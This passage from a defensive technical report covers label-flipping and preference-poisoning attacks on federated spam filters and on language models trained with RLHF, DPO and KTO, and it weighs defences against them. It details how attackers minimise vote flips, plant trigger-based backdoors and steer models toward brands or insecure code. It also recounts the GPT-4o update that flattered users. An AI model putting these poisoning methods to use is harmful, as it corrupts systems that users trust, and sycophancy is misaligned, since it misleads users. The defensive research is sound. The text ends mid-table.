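With 40% malicious clients, the model no longer recognised any dogs, yet its overall accuracy had fallen only from 78.3% to 74.4%.

The attack's effect depended heavily on when the malicious clients took part. When they left after round 75, recall recovered quickly and ended about where it would have been without an attack, although a few CIFAR-10 runs needed 50 to 100 extra rounds. When they joined at round 75, recall rose and fell with the number of them the server had just selected. Final recall was on average 12 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST when at least one malicious client took part in the last round than when none did.

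If five of 50 clients are malicious and five are drawn per round, about 42% of rounds include at least one malicious client, so the final model's quality depends partly on chance. An operator can reduce this dependence by drawing more clients per round and by testing several late models on a trusted dataset instead of deploying the last one.

An attacker can also make his devices more likely to be selected for a round. Tolpegin and colleagues point out that phones training Google's keyboard have to be charging and on wifi, so many honest phones are absent during the day. An attacker can keep his devices available all the time. When they made malicious clients more likely to be selected, and at least 10% of all clients were malicious, recall fell by more than 20 points. The audit should therefore measure an attacker's share of the clients in each round rather than his share of registered clients.

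### Small biases that add up

A frog-boiling client flips only a few labels so that no single update stands out. Honest updates also vary by chance. Suppose the client adds a bias of *b* standard deviations of this noise in the same direction every round. After *T* rounds, the bias totals *bT*. If the noise is independent between rounds, it partly cancels, and its total has a standard deviation of only √*T*. The ratio of bias to noise is therefore *b*√*T*, which grows with the number of rounds.

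| Rounds | Total bias (*b* = 0.1) | Standard deviation of total noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 900 | 90 | 30 | 3 |

A rule that judges each round alone always works from the first row, so it can't find this client. Keeping a running total makes it possible to flag the client after 900 rounds. Similar tests for a central pipeline appear later in the report.

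The client has to take part in those rounds. In the experiments by Tolpegin and colleagues, each client took part in about 20 of the 200 rounds, which would give a ratio of 0.45. If the provider had 10,000 honest clients, about 13 of them would exceed three standard deviations by chance.

A result on image generators suggests that weaker attacks also do more damage relative to the measurable deviation they cause. Shah and Ghosh (2026), in *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, studied models that draw a picture of whatever class the user names. They found that the damage grows in proportion to the strength of the poisoning, while the measurable deviation from the true pictures grows with the square of that strength. Halving the strength would halve the damage but cut the deviation to a quarter.

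### Clipping and momentum

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) argues for keeping a history. "Byzantine" clients may send anything, including updates that no training could produce. The standard defense was to replace the average of the updates with something less sensitive to extremes. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter, the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, and Krum picks the one update closest to most of the others.

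These rules can fail even without an attacker, because they ignore whatever is rare. In one test, each digit was half as common in the training data as the one before. Models trained with rules based on the median or on Krum reached at most about 75% accuracy, which is the combined share of the two most common digits.

These rules also can't detect a frog-boiling client that pushes the model in the same direction every round, because they would give the same results if the clients' names were shuffled each time. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, given enough clients, every rule of this kind fails to reach the best model on some training problems, however long training continues. The remaining error grows with the share of attackers and with the noise in honest updates, because that noise hides the attack.

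Their remedy has two parts. Each client *i* first averages its gradients *g* over time, which is called momentum:

*m*ᵢ (new) = (1 − β)*g*ᵢ + β*m*ᵢ (old)

The server starts from the previous round's result, *v*, and limits how far each of the *n* clients can pull it:

*v* (new) = *v* + (1/*n*) × the sum over clients of (*m*ᵢ − *v*) × min(1, τ/‖*m*ᵢ − *v*‖)

The double bars stand for length. If a client's update is within distance τ of *v*, the server uses it in full; otherwise, the server shortens the update's difference from *v* to length τ. If a fifth of the clients are malicious, they can together move *v* by at most 0.2τ per round. Momentum reduces the noise in honest clients' updates, so the operator can set τ lower without clipping them.

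Momentum at ordinary settings doesn't expose a very small bias. With β = 0.9, the noise left in *m* is about 0.23 standard deviations, more than twice a bias of 0.1. The bias would reach three times the noise only at a β of about 0.998. At lower settings, the method still limits how much an undetected attacker can add.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 against attacks that included label flipping, with 25 clients, five of them malicious in most runs. Momentum generally helped every rule, and centred clipping, their name for the second formula, was best in almost all the tests. Their proof assumes that all clients draw from the same data, that at most 10% are malicious, and that the malicious clients stay the same throughout. If the attacker can keep returning under new names, no method is guaranteed to work, so the provider has to verify who its clients are.

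### What each defence requires

Label flipping leaves a more specific trace than an arbitrary attack, but the trace is easy to miss in a large model. Jebreel and colleagues had one client train an 11-million-parameter network twice, first honestly and then with cats relabelled as dogs. The two updates were almost the same length and only 0.41 degrees apart, but the gradients for the cat and dog outputs alone were 115 degrees apart. Their defence, LFighter, picks the two outputs with the largest gradients, clusters the clients by those gradients, and discards the cluster that is smaller or more tightly packed.

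Tolpegin and colleagues also pooled the weights for one suspected class over many rounds and used principal component analysis to plot them in two dimensions. The malicious clients' weights formed a visibly separate group, even when those clients were only 2% of the total. The clients in these tests had similar data.

*The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, by Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, presents FoolsGold, a defence against a single attacker who controls many clients. FoolsGold reduces the weight of clients whose updates are too similar to each other. FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes from its own small labelled dataset. In *Federated Art Chase*, FLTrust cut the error on circles from 12.6% to 0.8%. When every client was malicious, it only delayed the attack by two rounds.

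| Defence | What the server examines | What the operator has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean, Krum | All updates, one round at a time | Honest clients have similar data |
| Centred clipping with momentum | Updates averaged over time | Similar data, and clients who can't change identity |
| LFighter | Last-layer gradients | Attackers are at most half of the clients with the class under attack |
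| FoolsGold | Similarity between updates | Honest clients differ more than attackers do |
| FLTrust | All updates and its own labelled set | The set is clean and represents the clients' data |
| AntiFLipper | One accuracy figure per client | Clients measure and report it truthfully |

Newer methods combine these ideas. FLGT derives a trusted direction from last-layer similarities, and FLAURA adds a hard filter. They still differ in the trusted data they assume, according to *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026).

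### AntiFLipper and self-reported accuracy

Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiFLipper*, avoid inspecting updates altogether. Each client tests the shared model on its own labels and reports the accuracy. A model trained mostly on honest labels will do badly on flipped ones. The server gives every client a trust score, and in each round changes it by

0.1 × (average accuracy − client's accuracy)²

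It adds this amount for clients above the average and subtracts it for those below, then rescales all the scores so they add up to 1. The server also uses the scores as weights when it averages the models. It permanently excludes any client whose score falls below 0.0005 in six rounds.

The tests used 100 clients for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 20 for CIFAR-10. In both, 40% of the clients were malicious and swapped all their labels in pairs, such as 0 with 1. "Uneven" means the clients had different mixes of classes. The figures are accuracies averaged over all training rounds.

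| Data | Plain averaging | Median | LFighter | AntiFLipper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, similar clients | 51.9% | 96.1% | 97.5% | 97.1% |
| MNIST, uneven clients | 54.0% | 95.7% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10, similar clients | 47.2% | 63.9% | 70.0% | 70.1% |
| CIFAR-10, uneven clients | 51.0% | 60.9% | 64.6% | 68.2% |

AntiFLipper identified every malicious client within 18 rounds and excluded no honest ones. It also worked when the attack began halfway through training or occurred only once every 15 rounds. On MNIST, its server step took 3 milliseconds, compared with 120 for LFighter. Its lead on CIFAR-10 data split unevenly among clients may be due to chance, since the paper doesn't report how much results vary between runs.

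All of this depends on truthful reports. Rahman and colleagues state their assumption that protected software measures the accuracy, and they acknowledge that a client who reports a figure near the average escapes any penalty. A client who reports a high figure does even better, because the formula increases that client's weight. For example, 20 clients might start with 5% of the weight each. If 19 of them report 70% accuracy in every round and one falsely reports 100%, that one has 12% of the weight after ten rounds and more than half after 78.

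Even when clients report truthfully, the rule is slow to catch one that flips labels on only a small slice of its data. Suppose one of 100 clients flips five of its 1,000 labels, all on mail from one sender, and its accuracy is half a point below average. It starts with a trust score of 0.01 and loses 0.0000025 per round, so it would take about 3,800 rounds to reach the threshold. A client that flips every label can lose its whole score in one round once the model is accurate. Because the penalty is squared, the rule is most lenient towards clients that attack slowly. The published tests don't cover partial flips of this kind.

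### When honest clients differ

A hospital's mail differs from a law firm's, and if the shared filter does poorly on medical mail, the hospital will report low accuracy round after round and AntiFLipper may exclude it. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and they tested only moderately uneven data. A running total has the same problem, because the hospital's honest differences also add up in proportion to *T*. A client's history can show that it is consistently unusual without showing whether the cause is an attack or unusual data.

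Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, argue that in this situation the operator may do better with the plain average. Their reasoning is that flipped labels can do only limited harm if the client otherwise follows the rules, since *p* − *y* never exceeds 1 in size. When honest clients already differ from one another by as much as a poisoned client does, a rule that suppresses outliers throws away honest information. Let δ be the share of poisoned clients and ξ the largest distance between one honest client's gradient and the honest average. Leaving out constants, the error that remains after long training is

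- δ²ξ² for the plain average
- δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² for the trimmed mean
- δξ² for centred clipping

In one set of experiments, one of ten clients flipped all its labels. When the clients held similar data, plain averaging of their updates was clearly the worst method for a simple classifier on MNIST. When each client held only one class, plain averaging was the best method, although every method did worse than training without an attack.

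LFighter also did worse than the plain average in the test by Peng and colleagues, but the test was outside its stated conditions. Jebreel and colleagues claim that LFighter works however the data are distributed, but when each client holds a single class, they require fewer attackers than clients who hold the target class. The test had one attacker and one client who held the target class.

Plain averaging is safe only if every client actually runs the provider's software. A client that can send any numbers could outweigh all the others with one enormous update. The provider could reject updates over a certain length, with the limit loose enough that honest hospitals stay under it, and average the rest. It still couldn't compare clients to check the labels on mail that only one of them receives, so it would have to ask that hospital for a small sample that its own staff can verify.

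## Handling preference votes used to retrain language models

Staff can check whether a message is spam, but a vote on a chatbot's answer records a preference, so they can seldom tell from a single vote whether the voter was honest. Companies still retrain language models on such votes. Suppose the mail provider adds an assistant that answers customers' questions. It sometimes shows two answers and asks which is better, and the provider retrains it every month on 20,000 of these choices. A label is flipped when the recorded choice is answer B but an honest voter would have chosen A.

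### How votes change a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the votes in two steps. The provider first trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer:

*r*_A − *r*_B = ln(share preferring A / share preferring B)

The provider then trains the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the assistant as it was before this training. The number τ sets the strength of the penalty. From the general solution given by Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, the best balance for two answers is

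new odds of A over B = reference odds × e^((*r*_A − *r*_B)/τ)

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims for the same result without a separate reward model. It adjusts the language model until the rewards implied by this formula fit the votes. A related method, KTO, learns from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer.

If 90% of honest voters prefer response A to response B, the gap in reward is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. Flipping 30% of the votes at random lowers A's observed share to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% and reduces the gap to 0.66. Flipping 60% lowers the share to 42% and the gap to −0.32, so the reward model scores B higher. Few attackers could flip 60% of all votes, but 60% of the votes on one product may be only a few dozen.

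The table shows the resulting odds for a reference model that gives both answers equally often.

| Votes flipped | Observed share for A | Gap | Odds of A over B, τ = 1 | Odds of A over B, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 9 to 1 | 3.5 billion to 1 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 1.9 to 1 | 760 to 1 |
| 60% | 42% | −0.32 | 1 to 1.4 | 1 to 25 |

Real training stops long before the odds reach billions to one. But with a weak penalty, the sign of the gap clearly matters more than its size.

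If honest voters prefer A to B by 90 to 10, an attacker who changes only votes for A needs to flip just over 40% of all votes to reverse the preference. If honest voters were split 55 to 45, the attacker would need to flip just over 5%.

The choice of reference model also determines whether small shifts add up over retraining rounds. Suppose an attacker keeps the vote at 51 to 49 in favour of B, a gap of 0.04. With τ = 0.1, one round multiplies the odds of B by about 1.5. If the provider always uses the original assistant as the reference, the odds stay at that level in later rounds. If it uses the previous round's assistant, the odds multiply again each round and grow about 55-fold after ten. The provider can limit this form of frog boiling, in which the baseline moves, by keeping the reference fixed for several rounds.

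### Choosing which votes to flip

Many pairs of answers get only one vote, so the reward model has to generalise from similar pairs. This gives an attacker some choice about which votes to flip. Kusaka and colleagues study an annotator who sets labels but can't change the prompts or the answers. In their model, a fixed network turns each answer into *n* numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. For pair *i*, let *d*ᵢ be the difference between the two answers' numbers, *y*ᵢ be 1 if the voter preferred the first answer and 0 otherwise, and *p*ᵢ be the probability that the reward model gives to that preference. The best-fitting reward model satisfies

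sum over all pairs of (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)*d*ᵢ = 0

The votes therefore affect the result only through *n* totals, the sums of *y*ᵢ*d*ᵢ. With 20,000 votes and 1,000 numbers per answer, many different sets of votes could give nearly the same totals and so nearly the same reward model. An attacker can start from any label-flipping attack and look for one that flips fewer votes but gives the same totals. Kusaka and colleagues do this with standard optimisation software and report large reductions in the number of flips, especially when *n* is small compared with the number of votes. Their theory allows fractional changes to votes, so the exact reduction in a real dataset may differ.

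*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses a simplified form of DPO in a similar way. Flipping a vote changes *p* − *y* by 1, so each flip shifts the gradient by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far. The attacker has to find flips whose shifts add up to the total shift he needs.

In a test on real preference data, the researchers' two search methods both found the right 7 label flips among 50 pairs. The researchers had chosen those flips first and used their effect as the target, so a solution was guaranteed to exist. The test shows that the search can work, but it doesn't show that seven flips can move a model to any target an attacker chooses.

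Their lower bound may be more useful to an operator. If β is the DPO setting that corresponds to τ, one flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β, so an attacker needs at least

(size of the shift required) / 2β

flips. An operator can calculate this for a particular outcome it fears, though only for the simplified model. In a full language model, the effect of a flip also depends on the model's current state.

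Attacks of this kind go back at least to 2023, when Wang, Wu and colleagues presented RLHFPoison. Kusaka and colleagues describe it as a label-only attack and say that both the RLHFPoison paper and a later study by Wu and colleagues found existing defences gave limited protection. Also in 2023, Rando and Tramèr used poisoned preference data to build a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests.

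### Attackers who also write the prompts

A chatbot's users choose what to ask as well as how to vote. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can use both. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give one of two answers, for example that a "wag" is an African animal or that no such species exists. When the model gives the false answer, he upvotes it. He never writes an answer, but his prompt contains the sentence he wants the model to learn.

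The simulation used Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, trained with KTO on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned. Before the attack, the model chose the false statement about invented things in 5% of two-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or in 65% if the attacker had added the question "What is a wag?" to his prompts. Random guessing would give about 50%, so the 51% result may mean only that the model no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

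The attack was much weaker when the questions had no listed answers. With up to 5,000 examples, as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its earlier answers about the invented animal. When 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, it gave the false answer 16% of the time.

Insecure code was an exception. Hillel and colleagues rewarded code that skips the check on a website's security certificate, and with only 200 poisoned examples the model wrote such code in 60% of open-ended tasks. They suggest that making a model favour something it already knows how to do is easier than teaching it a new fact. Votes on habits, such as coding style or which product to recommend, may therefore be easier to poison than votes on facts.

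They also repeated the test about invented things with DPO. They call the effect comparable to KTO's, but the DPO figures are much lower, at 11% on two-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. The training method may therefore matter a good deal.

In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the experimenters poisoned 10% of the preference pairs in a DPO run so that a mention of AI would trigger negative opinions about it. The models learned to rate the poisoned answers above the alternatives, but this carried over only partly to what they wrote in response to new prompts.

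*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested two attacks on 22 models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). One attack adds the trigger "What do you think?" to 5% of the prompts in UltraFeedback and swaps the preferred and rejected answers to those prompts. UltraFeedback is a public dataset that scores answers separately for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and following instructions. When the trigger was present, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, while honesty never fell by more than 12. Without the trigger, scores rarely changed by more than two points.

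The attacker in this experiment prefers to flip votes between two answers that are about equally good overall but differ in the quality he wants to damage. These flips are hard to notice because a reasonable voter might have chosen either answer.

The other attack also rewrites the preferred answers in 3% of the HH-RLHF dataset to mention a brand or a political topic. Its average success ranged from 0.7 points for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14B, and larger models were not reliably safer.

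Fu and colleagues' fitted curve for Llama-3-8B suggests that this attack has little effect when 1% of the data is poisoned, at least for one brand, although they conclude that even a little poisoned data can have a substantial effect. By that curve, the model mentions Tesla in 0.06% of answers with no poisoning, 0.25% with 1% of the data poisoned, 4.5% with 3%, and nearly 80% with 5%. An operator who could keep this attacker's share of the data below 1% would prevent nearly all the damage.

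| Attack | Sets labels | Writes prompts | Writes answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFPoison; Kusaka and colleagues; Yang and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Swapped answers with a trigger (Fu and colleagues) | Yes | Adds the trigger | No |
| Coin-flip prompts (Hillel and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Only through the prompt |
| Brand mentions (Fu and colleagues) | No | Adds the trigger | Yes |

Training methods designed for noisy votes don't necessarily stop deliberate flips. Fu and colleagues also tried the swapping attack on Llama-2-7B with five methods. DPO lost an average of 30.0 points, and rDPO, a version meant to tolerate noise, lost 28.6. The best of the five, IPO, lost 22.7. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO to defend against an attacker who can flip a limited number of votes, and notes that little work had been done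 on defending against attacks aimed at a particular outcome.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Votes can also push a model in a bad direction when nobody is attacking it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

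OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. According to the company's "early assessment", each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model more flattering by weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift. It doesn't call the votes the sole or main cause, and it doesn't mention an attack.

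A reward model cannot distinguish a widely shared preference from an organised campaign. If 60% of voters honestly prefer the flattering answer, the model learns a reward gap of 0.41 in favour of flattery, the same gap it would learn if an attacker had supplied the extra votes.

Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and judged the results partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of signal it had just added to training. The results of this trial and most other tests were good, but no test required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

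### Why 250 documents doesn't mean 250 votes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 documents were enough to put a backdoor into language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, all trained from scratch. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens (words or parts of words). After training, the models produced gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in their input.

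The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest model had over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, so 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's.

The attacker in Souly and colleagues' study writes whole documents, including both the trigger and the response to it. A voter who flips labels only chooses between answers that a model has already written, so each vote carries much less information. The study's trigger was also unlikely to appear in clean data, so more clean data did little to counteract it. For these reasons, the study's result with 250 documents does not show that 250 flipped votes can corrupt any chatbot.

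On an ordinary topic, honest votes offset false ones. If 90% of honest voters prefer A, an attacker has to flip 41 votes out of 100 to reverse the preference, but 4,001 out of 10,000. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Nika and colleagues, which found that an attacker who adds new preference pairs to steer a model towards a chosen policy also needs a number proportional to the size of the original dataset.

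The October study tested supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, but not preference training. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. But the attacker also supplied complete answers in that test, rather than votes. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

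The result is more relevant to an attacker who votes on his own prompts, because he can use an odd phrase or ask about something obscure so that nobody else votes on similar prompts. Hillel and colleagues found that 100 poisoned examples promoting false financial news, mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, still produced a 73% success rate on two-choice questions, compared with 34% before the attack. The ordinary examples were general feedback, and probably few concerned the false claims. As with the spam filter, protection comes mainly from honest votes on the attacked topic.

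### Checks on votes

An operator can start by limiting how many votes each account may cast on one topic. Suppose the mail provider's assistant gets 400 honest votes a month on antivirus software, and 360 of them prefer a neutral answer to one that promotes a particular product. The product's maker needs 321 extra votes to reverse the majority. If the only limit is 20 votes per account across all topics, 17 accounts are enough. If each account can vote only once on the topic, an attacker with 300 accounts fails to reverse the majority but still narrows it to 360 against 340, which cuts the log-odds in favor of the neutral answer from 2.20 to 0.06.

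Kusaka and colleagues give another reason to set such limits strictly. They calculate the range of reward models an operator must be prepared for if *k* labels come from an untrusted annotator, and this range can be much wider than you would expect from the number of flipped labels.

The provider should treat votes on users' own prompts especially carefully. Hillel and colleagues' coin-flip prompts contain the answer the attacker wants almost word for word, so the provider could leave out votes on answers that mostly repeat the prompt. This would lose some honest feedback on tasks such as proofreading, where good answers also repeat much of the prompt. A stricter rule would train only on pairs the provider selected and showed to users at random, which would stop the attacker from choosing the topic.

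Independent raters can show whether the votes on a topic are unusual. The provider draws a random sample of pairs and asks people it has chosen to judge them without seeing the original votes. Honest people won't always agree. If 90% of each group prefers A, a voter and a rater agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pairs. Agreement falls to 63% if an attacker has flipped 30% of the votes, and to 44% if the attacker has flipped 60%. With 100 pairs, chance variation is about four or five percentage points, so either drop would stand out.

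This comparison is weak when the two answers are about equally popular, and those are the pairs that Fu and colleagues' attacker prefers. If honest voters are split 55 to 45 and the attacker shifts the split to 49 to 51, agreement barely changes. The provider can improve the comparison by asking raters separate questions, such as which answer is more truthful and which is more helpful. It should also give them a written standard. Otherwise the raters may like flattery as much as the voters do, and their agreement with the voters would hide the problem.

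Finally, the provider should test the retrained assistant separately on each topic that someone has a reason to influence. In Hillel and colleagues' experiments, the model's answers on the attacked topic changed while its scores on a general knowledge test hardly moved. The tests should include open-ended questions, because customers ask those, and should not be scored using the same kind of votes as the training.

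Tests by topic can still miss a trigger. In another experiment, Fu and colleagues put the current year in every prompt and poisoned only those marked 2024 or 2025. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was 63 for prompts dated 2023 and 27 for those dated 2024. It was also low for 2026 and 2027, although no training example had mentioned those years. A provider whose prompts include the date should therefore also test with future dates.

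## Checking labels before training

Tests on a retrained model can miss a trigger that nobody thought to try, so operators should also look for suspicious labels before training. This check can find labels that look wrong but can't show whether someone mislabeled the data on purpose.

### The procedure

At the mail provider, the weekly check would have five steps:

1. Turn every message into features, a list of numbers that describes it. These could be word counts or the output of a neural network that reads the text.
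2. Give each label a score, which is higher the worse the label fits those features.
3. Choose a cut-off and flag every label that scores above it.
4. Have staff review the flagged labels, or remove those messages from the training set.
5. Retrain the filter on what is left and measure it on the trusted set, both overall and by slice.

Published methods differ mostly in step 2. In October 2026, Dey and Islam found that the choice of features in step 1 can matter more, and that an operator who skips step 5 may pick the wrong method.

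### What the flags contain

Suppose outsiders have flipped 1,000 of the provider's 100,000 labels. We'll assume for now that the other 99,000 are correct. A test catches 90% of the flipped labels and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones.

| | Flipped labels | Correct labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |

Only 15% of the flagged labels are flips. At one minute per message, reviewing them takes about 98 hours a week, enough work for two or three full-time staff. They would find a flip every six or seven minutes, compared with one every 100 minutes if they checked messages at random.

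Detecting more of the flips would hardly raise their share of the flags. If the test caught all 1,000, that share would rise only to 17%. Cutting the false-flag rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise it to 48%.

The review also finds accidental errors. If 3,000 of the other labels are wrong by accident and the test catches 90% of those too, about 43% of all flagged labels are wrong, counting both kinds. Staff can correct them without knowing which were malicious.

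Grouping the flags by account makes them far more informative. If the 1,000 flips came from 50 accounts with 20 clicks each, the test would flag about 18 labels from each account. An honest account with 20 clicks would have one flag on average, and only about one such account in 3,000 would have six or more, provided that false flags were independent.

In practice the test's mistakes aren't independent, because they fall mostly on unusual mail. Suppose 100 legitimate messages a week are in Welsh, and the test flags 60 of them because the provider has few similar messages to compare them with. If the provider removes all 60, the next filter has only 40 examples to learn from and may block more Welsh mail, a mistake that self-training would reinforce. To prevent this, the provider could limit the share of any group of messages that it removes automatically, and have someone who reads Welsh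 check the other flagged messages.

### Comparing a label with similar examples

The simplest score compares an example's label with the labels of its *k* nearest neighbours, the *k* examples with the most similar features:

*d*(*i*) = (number of the *k* neighbours whose label differs from example *i*'s) / *k*

If a message labelled "legitimate" has 20 neighbours and 17 of them are labelled "spam", its score is 0.85. A cut-off of 0.5 flags every message whose label differs from those of most of its neighbours. With 20 neighbours the score can take only 21 values, so many labels tie. Dey and Islam found 396 labels with the maximum score of 1 in one of their datasets, and the test could not rank them.

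The test relies on nearby labels being correct, so it can fail on a concentrated attack. In the example of the sender whose 400 messages are all spam, a spammer has relabelled 201 as legitimate. If each message's neighbours are the other 399, a flipped label differs from 49.9% of its neighbours' labels and a correct label from 50.4%. A cut-off of 0.5 then flags every correct label and none of the flipped ones. With only 100 flips, the test works well because a flipped label differs from 75% of its neighbours' labels and a correct one from 25%.

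In 2018, Paudice and colleagues used neighbours to change labels instead of removing examples. Their program gives an example the most common label among its neighbours if the share of neighbours with that label reaches a threshold. They tested this on a linear classifier against their own attack, with 20% of the labels flipped. Relabelling brought the error back to about its original level on the breast cancer data and Spambase, and close to it on the digits. Without an attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse.

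They set the threshold at one half and chose *k* using 100 examples that the attacker couldn't change. Using more neighbours helped when many labels had been flipped, while using fewer was slightly better when little or nothing had been flipped. A higher threshold gave less protection because the program changed fewer labels.

These tests favoured the defence because an attack that tries to do the most damage tends to flip examples far from the decision boundary, where comparing them with their neighbours easily exposes the wrong labels. Paudice and colleagues left subtler attacks, and those in which the flipped examples support each other, to future work.

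Automatically relabelling flagged examples is also riskier than removing them when most flags are false. If the mail provider reversed all 5,850 flagged labels, it would correct 900 flips but create 4,950 new errors, leaving 5,050 wrong labels, about five times as many as it started with. Paudice and colleagues expect such errors to fall about equally on both classes and so do little harm, but the provider can't rely on this if the errors fall mostly on unusual legitimate mail.

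A related score compares each example with the average features of each class:

*p*(*i*) = (similarity to the closest class average) − (similarity to the average of the class that the label names)

If a message labelled "legitimate" has a similarity of 0.40 to the average legitimate message and 0.65 to the average spam message, it scores 0.25. Any example closest to its own class average scores zero, as about 92% of the images did in two of Dey and Islam's datasets.

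Flipped labels distort the averages too, so Dey and Islam also tried a trimmed version, which leaves out the 20% of each class furthest from its average and then recalculates the average once. Two averages may be too few for mail, since fake invoices and advertisements for miracle cures have little in common. The provider would probably need an average for each common kind of message.

### Using a model's predictions

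*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) compares labels with a model's predictions. The free software package cleanlab implements the method. The operator splits the training data into, say, four parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the other three, so no label influences the prediction for its own example.

The method then sets a threshold for each class. The threshold for spam is the average spam probability that the models gave to messages labelled "spam". If this is 0.85, a message labelled "legitimate" with a spam probability of 0.9 counts as probably mislabelled. A message with a probability of 0.7 does not, although an ordinary filter would classify it as spam. If a message passes the thresholds for several classes, the method picks the most probable of them.

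These counts also give an estimate of how many labels are wrong in each direction. The operator can remove the counted examples, or the same number of examples whose given labels have the lowest probabilities. Because the thresholds come from the data, the operator doesn't have to choose a cut-off.

However, the method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an example's true class and not on its content. Northcutt and colleagues consider this reasonable for many datasets, since people are more likely to mistake a leopard for a jaguar than for a bathtub. They prove that, under this assumption, the method finds the errors exactly if the predictions are accurate enough. In tests on CIFAR-10, with labels switched at random between classes, it did better than seven other methods.

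An attacker who flips labels on one sender's mail violates the assumption, and splitting the data doesn't help much. With 201 flips among 400 messages, each model trains on about 150 flipped and 150 correct labels from that sender. Each model then gives the sender's other messages a spam probability of about one half, which is probably too low to pass the threshold for either class.

Müller and colleagues train one model on all the suspect data, without splitting it. They sort the training examples by the probability the model gives each one's label, find the steepest jump, and remove everything below it. They then retrain and repeat until the result settles. The operator doesn't need to know how many labels are wrong, but the method requires that the model hasn't memorised the wrong ones, so they stop training early. They report error rates at most half those of earlier defences on their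 small datasets.

The loss of a model trained to completion is a poor guide to which of its training labels are wrong. When Dey and Islam ranked labels by such a model's loss, they would have had to delete 14,382 correctly labelled images to catch 90% of 1,500 flips in one dataset, and 29,393 in another. They didn't use early stopping, so this doesn't directly test Müller and colleagues' method.

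### Looking for a hidden group

Spectral methods check examples that share a label together rather than one by one. Tran, Li and Madry's *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) starts from the idea that poisoning leaves two groups of examples under one label, a large correct group and a small mislabelled one. An operator can separate them if their averages are far enough apart compared with the spread within each group.

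The operator trains a neural network on the suspect data and collects its internal features for all examples that share a label. Principal component analysis then finds the direction in which these features vary most. The operator removes the examples that lie furthest from the average along that direction and retrains.

Principal component analysis fails to expose poisoned examples when clean examples vary more in some other direction. Suppose clean examples typically vary by ten units in one direction and by one unit in another, and the poisoned ones are shifted by three units in the second. The analysis picks the first direction, where the poisoned examples look ordinary.

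*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) corrects for this. It first reduces the features to fewer dimensions. It then estimates the centre and spread of the clean examples with methods that a few extreme points barely affect, and rescales the data so that clean examples vary equally in every direction, which makes the three-unit shift stand out. Finally, it scores each example mainly by how far it lies from the centre along the directions that still vary most, and removes the highest-scoring examples, up to 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned ones.

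They tested it on CIFAR-10 with a backdoor triggered by a single coloured pixel. The attacker had added pictures of trucks that contained the pixel and labelled them "deer". The table shows how often the retrained model mistook a truck with the pixel for a deer.

| Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
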